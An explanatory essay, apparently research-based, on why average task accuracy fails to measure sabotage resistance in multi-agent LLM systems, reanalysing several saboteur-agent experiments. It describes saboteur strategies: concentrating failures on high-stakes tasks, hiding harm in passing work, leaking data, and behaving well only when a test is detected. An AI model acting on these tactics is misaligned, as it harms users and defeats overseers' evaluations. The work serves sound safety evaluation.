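# Why average task accuracy is a poor measure of sabotage resistance

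## What sabotage resistance means and how agent systems are scored

Sabotage resistance is how well an AI system limits the harm a hostile part of it can cause. The term applies mainly to agent systems, in which one or more language models act through tools such as a code editor, a command line or an email account, and often pass work to one another. One model might plan a change to a program, another write it and a third check it. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of such teams, defines the members as participants that others can address separately and whose outputs can affect one another. Several members may run on the same underlying model.

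A saboteur is a component that deliberately causes harm and can choose when and how to do it. Its training may have given it harmful aims, or an outsider may have taken control of it. Developers usually rate agent systems by the share of test tasks they complete correctly, but a saboteur can do many of them correctly.

### How a coding task gets its mark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. In programming, the tasks often come from real bug reports. One such report, Grosse's *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, concerns Django, a widely used Python toolkit for building websites. Django's two username checks accepted a name with an invisible line break at the end. Both checks used a pattern ending in a dollar sign, which in Python matches at the end of a text and also just before a final line break. Replacing the dollar sign with `\Z`,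 which matches only at the very end, fixes the problem.

An agent working on this bug receives a description of it and a copy of the code from before the repair. It works alone until it submits a patch (a set of edits). *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) describes one such run. The agent found the cause when it first inspected the file, corrected the pattern on two lines, and wrote a short script that confirmed both checks now rejected a trailing line break. It also left three new test files behind.

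Scoring is automatic. *SWE-bench* (2023), the benchmark that established the format, runs two groups of tests on each patch. One group checks for the behavior the bug report calls for, and the other checks that whatever worked before still works. For the Django bug, this means roughly that the site must reject names ending in a line break and still accept ordinary ones. A patch that passes both groups counts as resolving the bug, and any other patch counts as a failure.

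Write yᵢ = 1 if the grader judges the final output of task i correct, and yᵢ = 0 if not. Over N tasks,

pass rate = (sum of all yᵢ) / N.

Task accuracy is another name for the same quantity. Strong systems now score close to the maximum. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) cleaned up the descriptions and grading of 642 coding tasks and tested eleven systems on them. Pass rates ranged from 87.2% to 99.4%. The best system, the model Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, failed four tasks.

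The score describes the whole agent system, not just the model, a point that *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) also makes about benchmarks of this kind. When Dan and colleagues ran the model Inkling with three sets of tools, it resolved between 84.1% and 91.6% of the tasks. The wording of the request can also matter. *XYEval* (2026), a test of how agents respond to bad advice, pairs a Django bug with a user's wrong guess about its cause. Gemini 3.5 Flash later described that guess as its own first thought.

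Pass-or-fail scoring also gives very different results the same score. *SWE-bench* distinguishes six possible results for a patch, including a "regression", in which the bug remains and something that used to work is now broken. That patch scores zero, the same as one that changes nothing important. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of average success rates in general, which count a harmless formatting error and the deletion of a user's files as the same failure.

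Passes can hide differences too, because tests rarely cover everything a patch does. Dan and colleagues discarded 33 tasks because their tests checked too little. One required the agent to build a cache, which stores data that a program will need again, and a cache that stored nothing would have passed. A pass also doesn't show how the agent arrived at its answer. On an earlier version of the tasks, one leading model copied the published solution word for word on 351 of the tasks it passed. It still passed only 237 of those once the researchers blocked access to the site.

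None of this makes the pass rate useless. It answers a question about competence, and on well-built tasks it answers it well.

### Accidents and saboteurs

Security engineers have long distinguished random failures from deliberately caused ones. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, describes ordinary reliability work as programming "Murphy's computer", where the program has to cope with random errors. Security work is "programming Satan's computer", a phrase from Anderson and Roger Needham, where an intelligent adversary repeatedly tries to make things fail in the worst way and at the worst time.

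The timing of failures matters a lot, even when their number stays the same. Suppose an agent system makes 1,000 code changes, ten of which touch the payment system. An accidental fault that spoils one change in a hundred, regardless of the stakes, will spoil about ten changes. On average, only 0.1 of those will be payment changes, so the fault will usually spoil none of them. A saboteur that also spoils ten changes can choose the ten that touch payments.

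The two cases differ in their objective, and knowing that an act was deliberate is not enough to tell them apart. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) classifies the faults of computer systems and separates malicious faults, which somebody introduces to cause harm, from all others. Some of the others are deliberate. For example, an operator who breaks a procedure to deal with an emergency, without realizing the damage this may do, causes a deliberate but non-malicious fault. An agent that sidesteps a restriction just to finish its task would seem to fall into the same class.

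Random testing is much better for assessing the risk of accidents than the risk of sabotage. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a paper about inputs crafted to fool machine-learning systems, considers a system that fails once in a billion uses. A test on a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of showing even one failure, but an adversary can search for that failure directly. Average performance is also far easier to measure. The mean of a few hundred samples is often enough, whereas worst-case performance usually can't be calculated exactly, so testers have to approximate it.

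Even a careful reliability score does not measure sabotage resistance. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models with twelve measures of reliability. Their tests included making tools time out, reordering data fields and rewording instructions. They state that they studied natural variation and incidental faults and excluded attacks, so a good result on their measures shows that a system can cope with accidental problems.

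### Why a claim of resistance needs a threat model

The claim that a system resists sabotage needs a threat model before anyone can test it. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, controls and can spend. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim about a defense is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. If a critic demonstrates a successful attack, the developer can always reply that the claim was never meant to cover attacks of that kind. A critic could also defeat any defense by assuming an attacker who can rewrite the model's parameters at will.

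The attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful attack. An attacker may want to slip one harmful change into a program or make the whole system useless, and a defense may stop one without stopping the other.

Security designers usually assume that the attacker understands how the defense works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and hard to extract. The assumption seems especially sensible for saboteurs, since a component that works inside a system every day has many chances to learn how the system reviews work.

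An attacker's control depends partly on its position in the system. Yang and colleagues distinguish attackers who control outside content, act as users, control one or more members of the team, or control shared machinery such as the coordinator or the defense itself. The saboteur here is normally a member. Position alone doesn't determine control, because two members may differ in which messages, tools and shared records they can alter. Yang and colleagues therefore also want a threat model to specify who and what the defense protects, and how long the attacker's influence lasts.

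The last item, the attacker's resources, covers time, computing power and the number of attempts. A system that resists one attempt may still fail if the attacker can make a hundred.

Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack refutes a defense only if it stays within the defense's stated threat model. If a developer claims resistance to one hostile code-writing model, an attack that also takes over the reviewer may be well worth knowing about, but it does not refute that claim.

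### Attack success rates and their denominators

The most common security score is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define it in *Comparison requires valid measurement* as the fraction of attacks that a human or automatic judge deems successful. Lower scores are better, unlike with the pass rate.

An attack success rate needs to be stated with its denominator every time, because the same results can correctly give different rates. Suppose a tester tries five attacks on each of 20 scenarios, and 12 of the 100 attempts succeed, spread over nine scenarios. The attacks succeeded in 12% of attempts, but at least one attack succeeded in 45% of scenarios (9 out of 20).

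Of the 44 evaluation works that Yang and colleagues audited, 13 computed an attack success rate, but they did not all count the same event. A rate of 60% in one benchmark may therefore measure something quite different from 60% in another. Yang and colleagues recommend more explicit names, such as a per-message or per-run rate. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise says that success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and that readers cannot compare them directly across threat models.

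Chouldechova and colleagues explain when two measured rates can be fairly compared. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on a criterion of success, a distribution of attacker goals, and the conditions of the attack. Two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities and if each rate is a valid measurement of its own. They give the example of a new medical treatment whose two-year survival rate is higher than the old treatment's three-year rate, which would not show that the new treatment is better, however many patients took part. They think attack studies often make this sort of mistake.

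Even a well-defined rate can mix trivial and serious harm. In January 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of agent hijacking, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that the agent reads. CAISI's *Technical Blog* reports that attacks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 57% of the time on average across five malicious tasks. That average gives the same weight to sending a harmless email to a stranger as to taking a user's files and demanding a ransom for them.

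### Three entries for each output

A tester measuring sabotage resistance can avoid much of this trouble by recording three things about each output: whether the task passed, how much harm the output would do if nothing stopped it, and whether someone or something caught the harm before it took effect.

Earlier researchers have kept these separate. Avižienis and colleagues grade failures by their consequences, from minor to catastrophic, and separately by whether the system signals them to its users. Rabanser and colleagues count how often an agent breaks a rule and score the severity of the worst breach in each task as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Four imaginary patches for the Django bug illustrate the entries.

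| Patch | Passed? | Harm | Caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the pattern | Yes | None | Nothing to catch |
| Leaves the bug as it was | No | No new harm | Nothing to catch |
| Corrects the pattern and weakens the login code; a reviewer stops it | Yes | Serious if released | Yes |
| Corrects the pattern and weakens the login code; nobody notices | Yes | Serious | No |

The pass rate uses only the "Passed?" column, so three of these four patches look identical to it. Other measures draw on the remaining columns, or on repeated and deliberate attacks, and each answers its own question:

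- Harmful output rate: how often does the system produce something harmful?
- Undetected harm rate: how often does harm take effect because nothing caught it?
- False-alarm rate: how often does a detector flag harmless work?
- Success of the strongest attack: how often does an attacker succeed after tuning the attack to this particular system?
- Success within k attempts: how likely is at least one success if the attacker can try k times?
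- Conditional value at risk (CVaR): how large is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, or in some other small share?

### Two invented systems

In this invented example, systems A and B each handle 10,000 code changes. In both, one of the models that write code is a saboteur that tries to get a harmful change past tests and a review and out to users. It can't alter the tests or the review, and it gets one attempt at each change. Changes that fail the tests are discarded and harm nobody.

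| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes handled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Changes that pass | 9,150 | 8,600 |
| Harmful changes among those that pass | 40 | 200 |
| Harmful changes that review catches | 10 | 199 |

System A's task accuracy is 9,150 / 10,000 = 91.5%, and System B's is 8,600 / 10,000 = 86%, so A leads by 5.5 percentage points. If the results of separate changes are independent, that gap is about twelve times its standard error, and chance is not a plausible explanation. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would choose A. These accuracies use only the first two rows of the table. The other measures will use the same figures but also count the harmful changes.

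## Why a saboteur can leave average accuracy almost unchanged

Task accuracy gives every task the same weight and depends only on whether each final output passes. A saboteur can exploit this by spoiling a few high-stakes tasks or by doing damage in outputs that still pass. If a system already fails most of its tasks, even constant sabotage can lower its accuracy only slightly.

### A few failures disappear in the average

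If a saboteur spoils m out of N tasks, the pass rate falls by at most m / N, which happens when all m tasks would otherwise have passed. Spoiling one task in 1,000 therefore lowers the pass rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Benchmark scores are much less precise than that. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a larger pool of possible tasks. If the system passes each one with probability p, a single result (1 or 0) has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is the square root of that:

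SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a system that scores 90% on a 500-task benchmark, the standard error is √(0.09 / 500) = 0.0134, or about 1.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy therefore runs from about 87.4% to 92.6%. Our saboteur spoils one task in 1,000, so it can lower average accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, about a thirteenth of the standard error. A random sample of 500 tasks has about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of including none of the tasks it spoils.

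A tester who can run the system both with and without the saboteur should compare the two on the same tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how precise such comparisons are on SWE-bench Verified, a curated set of 500 SWE-bench tasks. With one run per task, the difference between two systems of similar ability has about the same standard error as a single score. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks needed, which for this case becomes

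n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / δ²,

where δ is the fall in accuracy that the tester wants to detect. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. For a fall of 0.1 points from 90%, n is about 700,000 tasks. Turned around, the formula gives 3.8 points as the smallest fall that 500 tasks can reliably reveal. A saboteur that picked tasks at random would have to spoil about 21 of the 500 to cause it.

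The standard error of an accuracy score p shrinks as p approaches 100%, because it depends on p(1 − p). The best system that Dan and colleagues tested failed only four of 642 tasks, which gives a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. That is still three times the 0.1-point drop a saboteur would cause by spoiling one task in 1,000.

Repeating a test reveals part of this error. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, testing each setup ten times. For each setup, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the models' temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness from their choice of words, did not eliminate the variation.

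Other errors add to the sampling error. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers at Anthropic varied only the computing resources available to an agent. Scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, differed by 6 points between the tightest and loosest limits. On SWE-bench, five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points, about fifteen times the largest fall that our saboteur could cause. The grading can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the original SWE-Bench Pro were broken.

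### The saboteur chooses which tasks fail

A few failures can do far more damage when a saboteur chooses them, as the earlier example of payment changes showed. Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that standard engineering methods for estimating risk suit hazards that strike at random, such as earthquakes, but not an attacker who studies the defenses first.

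The difference fits into one line of algebra. Pick a task at random. Let S be the loss if it fails, and let F be 1 if it does fail and 0 if it doesn't. Assume for the moment that only failed tasks cause losses, so that the loss is S × F. By the definition of covariance, the expected loss per task is

E[SF] = E[S] E[F] + Cov(S, F).

E[S] is the average stake, and E[F] is the failure rate, which is 1 minus the accuracy. The covariance of S and F is zero if failures are unrelated to the stakes, and positive if they concentrate on high-stakes tasks. We can calculate E[F] from the accuracy, but not E[S] or the covariance.

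Consider 1,000 tasks, of which ten would each cost $1 million if they failed and 990 would each cost $100. Exactly ten tasks fail.

| Which ten tasks fail | Accuracy | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only $100 tasks | 99% | $1,000 |
| Ten at random | 99% | About $101,000 on average |
| Ten at random from a shortlist of 100 that includes every $1 million task | 99% | About $1 million on average |
| The ten $1 million tasks | 99% | $10 million |

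The average stake is (10 × $1,000,000 + 990 × $100) / 1,000 = $10,099. If failures are random, the covariance is zero, so the expected loss is $10,099 × 0.01 = $100.99 per task, or $100,990 in total. Almost all of that comes from the roughly 10% of cases in which at least one expensive task fails. In the other 90%, the ten failures miss all the expensive tasks and cost $1,000.

When the saboteur picks the ten most expensive tasks, the loss is $10,000 per task. The first term of the formula is still $100.99, and the covariance is the other $9,899.01. The shortlist in the third row shows that the saboteur doesn't need to know the stakes perfectly.

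Ranking systems by accuracy can put them in the wrong order. A saboteur that spoils a single $1 million task leaves accuracy at 99.9%, while ten random failures would lower it to 99% but do only about a tenth as much damage on average. Risk analysts have argued over a similar problem in how US agencies used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. The agencies multiplied the threat of an attack, the vulnerability of the target and the consequences. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that the product ignores correlations among the three. In a reply to a critic, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox added that these correlations can reverse the formula's rankings.

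The covariance depends on what the attacker knows and how long the attacker will wait, so we can't measure it once and correct for it. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker acts only when the chance of success exceeds some threshold. A more patient attacker sets a higher threshold, so attacks are rarer and succeed more often. A patient saboteur would likewise spoil fewer tasks, which would leave average accuracy higher.

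In another of their examples, an attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. A defender who goes by these averages expects plan B and spends the whole budget defending against it. But an attacker who can find out beforehand whether B will work switches to A whenever it won't. Against this attacker, defending only against B would save 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget between the two plans would save 576,000.

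A tester can recover the missing information by recording the stakes of the tasks that fail, because the expected loss also equals the failure rate times the average stake among failures. Rabanser and colleagues calculate their safety score similarly, multiplying the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those breaches. They keep this score out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the other 1%. However, their severity scale counts the worst breaches only four times as much as the mildest, whereas the stakes in the example above differ by a factor of 10,000.

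### Harm in work that passes

So far only failed tasks have caused losses. If H is the harm done by an output that passes, the loss on a task becomes

S × F + H × (1 − F).

Accuracy doesn't depend on H. A saboteur that works only through passing outputs doesn't lower accuracy, however many tasks it sabotages, so the limit of 0.1 points per thousandth of the tasks can't be used to infer how often it acts. All 200 harmful changes in the invented system B were in passing outputs.

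How much harm goes undetected depends on what the tests check. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes an agent's patch for SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, that passed SWE-bench's tests. An additional, automatically generated test revealed a case where the developers' fix correctly raised an error and the agent's patch did not.

Human reviewers find many problems that the tests miss. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests and were written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions for the study, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

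These were ordinary shortcomings, not sabotage, and the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would. Maintainers can also reject harmless patches. So the study doesn't measure how often harmful code passes, but it suggests that passing the tests leaves much about a patch unknown.

Better tests would catch more sabotage but not all of it, because some harm never appears in the final output. For example, an agent could leak confidential files while it works and then submit a flawless patch.

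### Why a weak system looks resistant

Some testers measure sabotage by how far accuracy falls when a saboteur joins the system, but the fall also depends on the system's original accuracy. If the system normally passes a share p₀ of its tasks, and the saboteur spoils a random share q of them, the new pass rate is p₀(1 − q), a fall of q × p₀.

A saboteur that spoils 20% of tasks would cut a strong system's accuracy from 90% to 72%, an obvious drop, but a weak system's only from 10% to 8%, even though it is equally active in both. A system that passed no tasks would lose nothing, so ranking systems by the size of the drop would rate this useless system the most resistant. Experiments with saboteur agents have also run into this problem.

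One remedy is to divide accuracy under sabotage by normal accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues do this for accidental faults, capping the ratio at 1. In the example, both systems get 0.8, which correctly reflects that the saboteur spoiled a fifth of each system's successes.

However, the ratio becomes very imprecise for weak systems. With 500 tasks in each condition and independent results, its standard error is about 0.025 for the strong system and 0.16 for the weak one. For the weak system, a true ratio of 0.8 could easily come out near 1, which would suggest that the saboteur had no effect. The ratio is undefined for a system that never passes.

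Dividing also doesn't account for how much harm a failure causes, because accuracy doesn't measure it. When a system was going to fail a task anyway, sabotaging that task doesn't lower accuracy, even if a harmless failure becomes one that deletes a database. The weak system fails 90% of its tasks, so a saboteur there has many chances to cause harm without lowering accuracy.

Other measures built from passes and failures can also give a weak system a high score. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of an agent's results on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that pass. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score of 1. That is reasonable for consistency, since the agent's behavior is predictable, but it would be a poor reason to trust the agent.

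### What a stable score rules out

Crude or frequent sabotage lowers average accuracy, so a stable score does rule out some attacks. If a component spoiled every fifth task of a capable system, an ordinary benchmark would reveal it. An attacker who only wants to make the system useless has to lower its accuracy, so accuracy is the right measure for that goal.

Suppose a tester runs 500 tasks with and without a component suspected of sabotage, under otherwise identical conditions, and the system scores 90% both times. By Wang's rule of thumb, the difference has a standard error of about 1.34 points. A one-sided 95% limit lies 1.645 standard errors above the observed difference of zero, at about 2.2 points. The tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the component causes a net fall in the pass rate of at most about 2.2 points on tasks like these, as long as it behaves as it did in the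 test.

The limit is on net failures because a capable saboteur could make up for the tasks it spoils by solving others that the system would have failed. It covers only the pass rate, so it doesn't restrict harm in passing work or extra harm on tasks that would have failed anyway. It also limits the number of failures regardless of their cost. In the example with 1,000 tasks, a fall of 2.2 points allows 22 failures, more than enough to spoil all ten of the expensive tasks.

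Repeated runs can tighten the limit. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same version of a model, and found that most of the error came from run-to-run variation, which averaging reduces. Averaging 36 runs per task would allow a tester to detect effects about a quarter of the size. If a comparison of one system with and without a saboteur behaved similarly, as it might, the limit would fall from 2.2 points to about 0.5, but the test would require 36,000 agent runs. This is about the best limit that average accuracy can give, and it still leaves room for five failures in 1,000 tasks, which could cost $5 million. Repeating the same 500 tasks also can't reveal sabotage of a rare kind of task they don't include. Counting harmful outputs directly can give firmer limits, for example through the "rule of three" for events that never occur in a test.

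The comparison also requires a clean version of the system, which may not exist. If a model acquired harmful aims during training, every score it has received includes the effects of those aims. In that case, a score that stays at 90% from month to month shows at most that the saboteur hasn't become much more destructive.

### A saboteur that behaves well in tests

The hardest condition to ensure is that the saboteur behaves as it did in the test. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyzes what testers can learn from a model's outputs alone when its behavior depends on a trigger that is rare in tests and common in use. The trigger can be innocent. For example, a self-driving car tested on mostly dry roads may meet snow on every trip if it is sold in a cold region. For a saboteur, the trigger could be any sign that the work is real rather than a test.

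Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives the same outputs except when the trigger is present. Let the trigger appear in a share ε of test inputs and a share δ of real ones, and let L be the difference in average loss that it makes when present. A tester who draws m random test inputs sees no trigger at all with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, and in that case the two models look identical. Srivastava proves that, for at least one of the two models, any estimate of the risk in real use will be wrong on average by at least

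(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

If the trigger appears in one test input in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the trigger never appears in tests, ε is zero and the minimum error stays at δL / 4 regardless of the number of tests.

The proof assumes that test inputs are random and that the unsafe model imitates the safe one perfectly until the trigger appears. It doesn't show that any existing model does this. The limit is much weaker for testers who choose each input based on earlier answers, unless the trigger works like a cryptographic key that they don't have. Testers can also bring ε closer to δ by making tests more like real work.

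Replacing accuracy with another measure doesn't remove the problem. If a saboteur can recognize a test and behaves well throughout it, the number of harmful outputs will be just as reassuring as the pass rate. Srivastava therefore argues for safeguards beyond such tests, including monitoring the system in use and examining the model's internal workings.

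## What experiments with saboteur agents found when scored by accuracy

In most experiments with saboteur agents, researchers give a team of models a set of test tasks, turn one member into a saboteur, repeat the tasks and report how far accuracy falls. They usually tell the saboteur to spoil every task it touches, so accuracy is a sensible measure of the disruption. But the size of the change, and sometimes its direction, depends on how researchers average the results. Several papers include enough detail to recalculate their results with a different average.

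### How a team's structure affects the fall

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared three ways of organizing a team of agents. In a linear team, each agent hands its work to the next. In a flat team, all the agents talk to one another. In a hierarchical team, one agent directs or judges the others. The researchers tested two systems of each kind, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are both old models now. The tasks were HumanEval (164 short Python problems), 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 translations, and 80 judgments about which of two chatbot answers was better.

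One agent in each team was faulty. In half the tests the researchers changed the agent itself, and in the other half they put errors into its messages. On average, scores fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, 10.5 in flat ones and 23.7 in linear ones.

All three kinds of team had nearly the same normal scores, 53 to 56 with GPT-3.5 and 67 to 68 with GPT-4o, so a lower normal score doesn't explain why hierarchical teams lost the fewest points. The ranking is the same when each loss is divided by the normal score: about 9% for hierarchical teams, and 17% and 39% for the other two. The paper uses both scales. The 5.5% in its abstract is a fall in points, while the 12.1% and 9.2% in its conclusion are shares of the normal score for hierarchical teams running GPT-3.5.

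The linear, flat and hierarchical averages are not fully comparable, because one linear system and one flat system did only the programming task. Weighting every result equally is the only way to reproduce the published figures, so programming makes up two-fifths of the linear and flat averages but a quarter of the hierarchical one. Accuracy also fell most on programming, by an average of 22.6 points, compared with 4.7 for translation.

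For GPT-3.5 teams with errors in their messages, the paper gives enough detail to weight the four tasks equally. Doing so shrinks the accuracy loss from 17.4 to 14.4 points for linear teams and from 14.1 to 9.7 for flat teams, while hierarchical teams still lose 4.9, so the order stays the same. On programming alone, flat teams lost the most at 31.7 points, followed by linear teams at 29.3 and hierarchical teams at 15.9. Errors in messages also hurt flat teams more than linear ones with another model, LLaMA 3.1 70B. The advantage of hierarchy therefore holds up well under different averages, but the order of flat and linear teams changes with the task and model.

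Measuring losses in percentage points or as a share of successes can change how two systems compare. MetaGPT, a linear team, and AgentVerse, a hierarchical one, both lost 23.2 percentage points on HumanEval. But MetaGPT normally solved 50% of the problems and AgentVerse 72.6%, so MetaGPT lost 46% of its successes and AgentVerse 32%.

The result also depends on which role the saboteur has. In the main experiment, the faulty member of a hierarchical team was always a worker rather than the agent in charge. In a smaller test on arithmetic, a faulty solver lowered AgentVerse's accuracy from 28% to 20%, and adding a faulty planner lowered it to 12%. A saboteur that could choose its role would probably choose planner, and the ranking of structures is little evidence about that case.

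Huang and colleagues also varied how often the faulty agent made errors. When all its messages contained errors, the average HumanEval score fell from 64.7% to 39.2%. When only a fifth of them did, the average fell to 60.6%, a loss of about seven problems, and MetaGPT's score rose slightly. This dilution is expected when a saboteur holds back. But the errors were in random messages, so the experiment can't show how much damage a saboteur could do by saving them for important work.

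Newer studies often keep this design. *MA-Mesh* (2026) targets each agent independently with a probability of 20%. If a tester redraws the targets for every run, about a third of the runs with a five-agent team (0.8⁵) will contain no attacked agent, and those runs raise the average. *Taming "Zombie" Agents* (2026) compromises one agent per round and ranks systems by their average loss of performance.

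### Larger models and a repair stage

Linear teams may do badly because no agent in them can repair the damage. To test this, McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, rebuilt MetaGPT as a strict chain. Three agents plan the work, an engineer writes the code, and a reviewer comments on the code but cannot change it. They ran HumanEval with ten models from two families, once with an honest engineer and once with an engineer told to insert subtle bugs. In a second version of the chain, the reviewer could pass its report to another engineer for repair. All the agents in a run used the same model.

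These are the results for the Qwen 3.5 family, in problems solved out of 164:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Honest engineer | Saboteur | Problems lost | Problems lost with a repair stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 101 | 97 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 138 | 134 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 150 | 116 | 34 | 1 |
| 27 | 160 | 72 | 88 | 1 |

Without repair, the fall in accuracy grew from zero to 53.7 points as the models got larger. Only part of that growth is because weak systems have little accuracy to lose. The 4-billion model normally solved 138 problems and lost 3% of them to the saboteur, while the largest model lost 55%. So larger models make more damaging saboteurs, at least in this family, even when the loss is measured as a share of the problems a model normally solves. The pattern was less smooth in the other family, Gemma 3, where the fall was 27.4 points at 12 billion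 parameters and 23.8 at 27 billion.

The repair stage cut the largest model's drop in accuracy to 0.6 points, or one problem in 164. This large effect suggests that a chain structure doesn't make agents inevitably vulnerable to sabotage. But one failure is too few to measure a small risk precisely. If we treat the 160 problems that the model normally solves as a random sample, the result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3% of attacked tasks. In the single failure, the reviewer found the bug and described it correctly, but the program that read its report skipped the repair by mistake. McAllister and colleagues regard this as a one-off implementation issue, which seems fair as a judgment of the reviewer, but the system still delivered the faulty code.

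They also conclude that repair restores "statistical parity", because no model's remaining drop was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Each drop on its own could be chance. But across all five models in the Gemma results, the saboteur broke 25 correct results and accidentally turned 5 failures into passes. The models share the same problems, so these are not 30 independent observations, but such a lopsided split is hard to attribute to chance. I think the data show that repair removes most of the damage, but not all of it.

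The saboteur followed one fixed set of instructions and never adapted to the reviewer. The researchers leave adaptive attacks to later work and warn that bugs may be much harder to find in large programs than in short exercises.

With the largest model and no repair stage, 72 solutions passed even though the engineer had orders to put bugs in all of them. The engineer may have failed to do so, or the tests may have missed some of the bugs. We can't tell which from the scores, but the researchers have released the full records of their runs, so somebody could check the 72 solutions with stricter tests.

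### Gains that cancel losses

A fall in accuracy reflects only net failures, so accidental gains can hide some of the damage. With the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and a repair stage, the saboteur made the team fail 11 problems it had otherwise solved, but the team also solved 3 it had otherwise failed, so the reported loss was 8.

Sometimes the gains are larger. The 4-billion Gemma model, working with MetaGPT's original instructions and no repair stage, solved 50 problems with an honest engineer and 66 with a saboteur. The saboteur broke 16 of the original 50 solutions, but the team solved 32 new problems. McAllister and colleagues think that the small model tended to plan without writing any code, and that the more detailed malicious instructions may have kept it on task. The net gain in accuracy makes this saboteur look like an asset and hides the 16 solutions it broke.

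Huang and colleagues saw similar gains, including one of up to 12.1% when they planted errors in a debating team's messages. They suggest that a glaring error can prompt another agent to ask for a correction, which may also remove an older mistake that nobody had noticed. They also suggest that an odd message can break up a repetitive debate between copies of the same model. These explanations are plausible, but they don't give us a reason to call a system resistant to sabotage.

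A simple fix is to run the same tasks with and without the saboteur and publish both how many tasks broke and how many improved by accident, as McAllister and colleagues did.

### Two safety tests that moved in opposite directions

Gains and losses can also cancel out across benchmarks. In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) added one malicious model to a pool of five ordinary models, all versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They made malicious models in four ways and used ten benchmarks to test eight methods of combining the models in the pool. Their headline results are average falls of 7.12% in reasoning and 7.94% in safety, with a worst case of about 35%.

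All of these figures are percentages of the normal score, not points. The safety figure averages two benchmarks with 1,000 test questions each. CocoNot tests whether a system declines requests that it shouldn't simply carry out, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. Recalculating from the published scores gives an average fall of 22.05% on CocoNot and an average rise of 6.17% on SafetyBench, which together average to the reported 7.94% fall.

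The effect is clearest in the results row for a graph router, a small neural network that decides which model in the pool should answer each question. The malicious model there had been trained by reinforcement learning with the rewards reversed, so that bad answers received higher rewards.

| Benchmark | Correct without saboteur | Correct with saboteur | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CocoNot (1,000 questions) | 613 | 184 | −429 |
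| SafetyBench (1,000 questions) | 515 | 777 | +262 |
| Both (2,000 questions) | 1,128 | 961 | −167 |

The combined score fell by about 8 points, from 56.4% to 48.1%, which understates the damage. The system lost most of its ability to decline improper requests, but large gains on a quiz about safety offset part of that loss in the combined score.

The SafetyBench score rose to 77.7%, presumably because the router began sending those questions to better models than before. The malicious model's own answers can't explain the rise, because it scored only 37.7% when it worked alone. The published scores don't show which model answered each question, so they aren't enough to confirm the change in routing.

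The reported worst case, a loss of 34.99%, is itself an average across all ten benchmarks, for the graph router with a different malicious model. The published scores give this figure only if each benchmark is weighted by its number of questions. If all ten count equally, the loss is 33% of the normal score, or 18 points. The worst single result was on CocoNot, where this malicious model lowered the score from 61.3% to 16.8%, a loss of 73%, or about twice the reported worst case.

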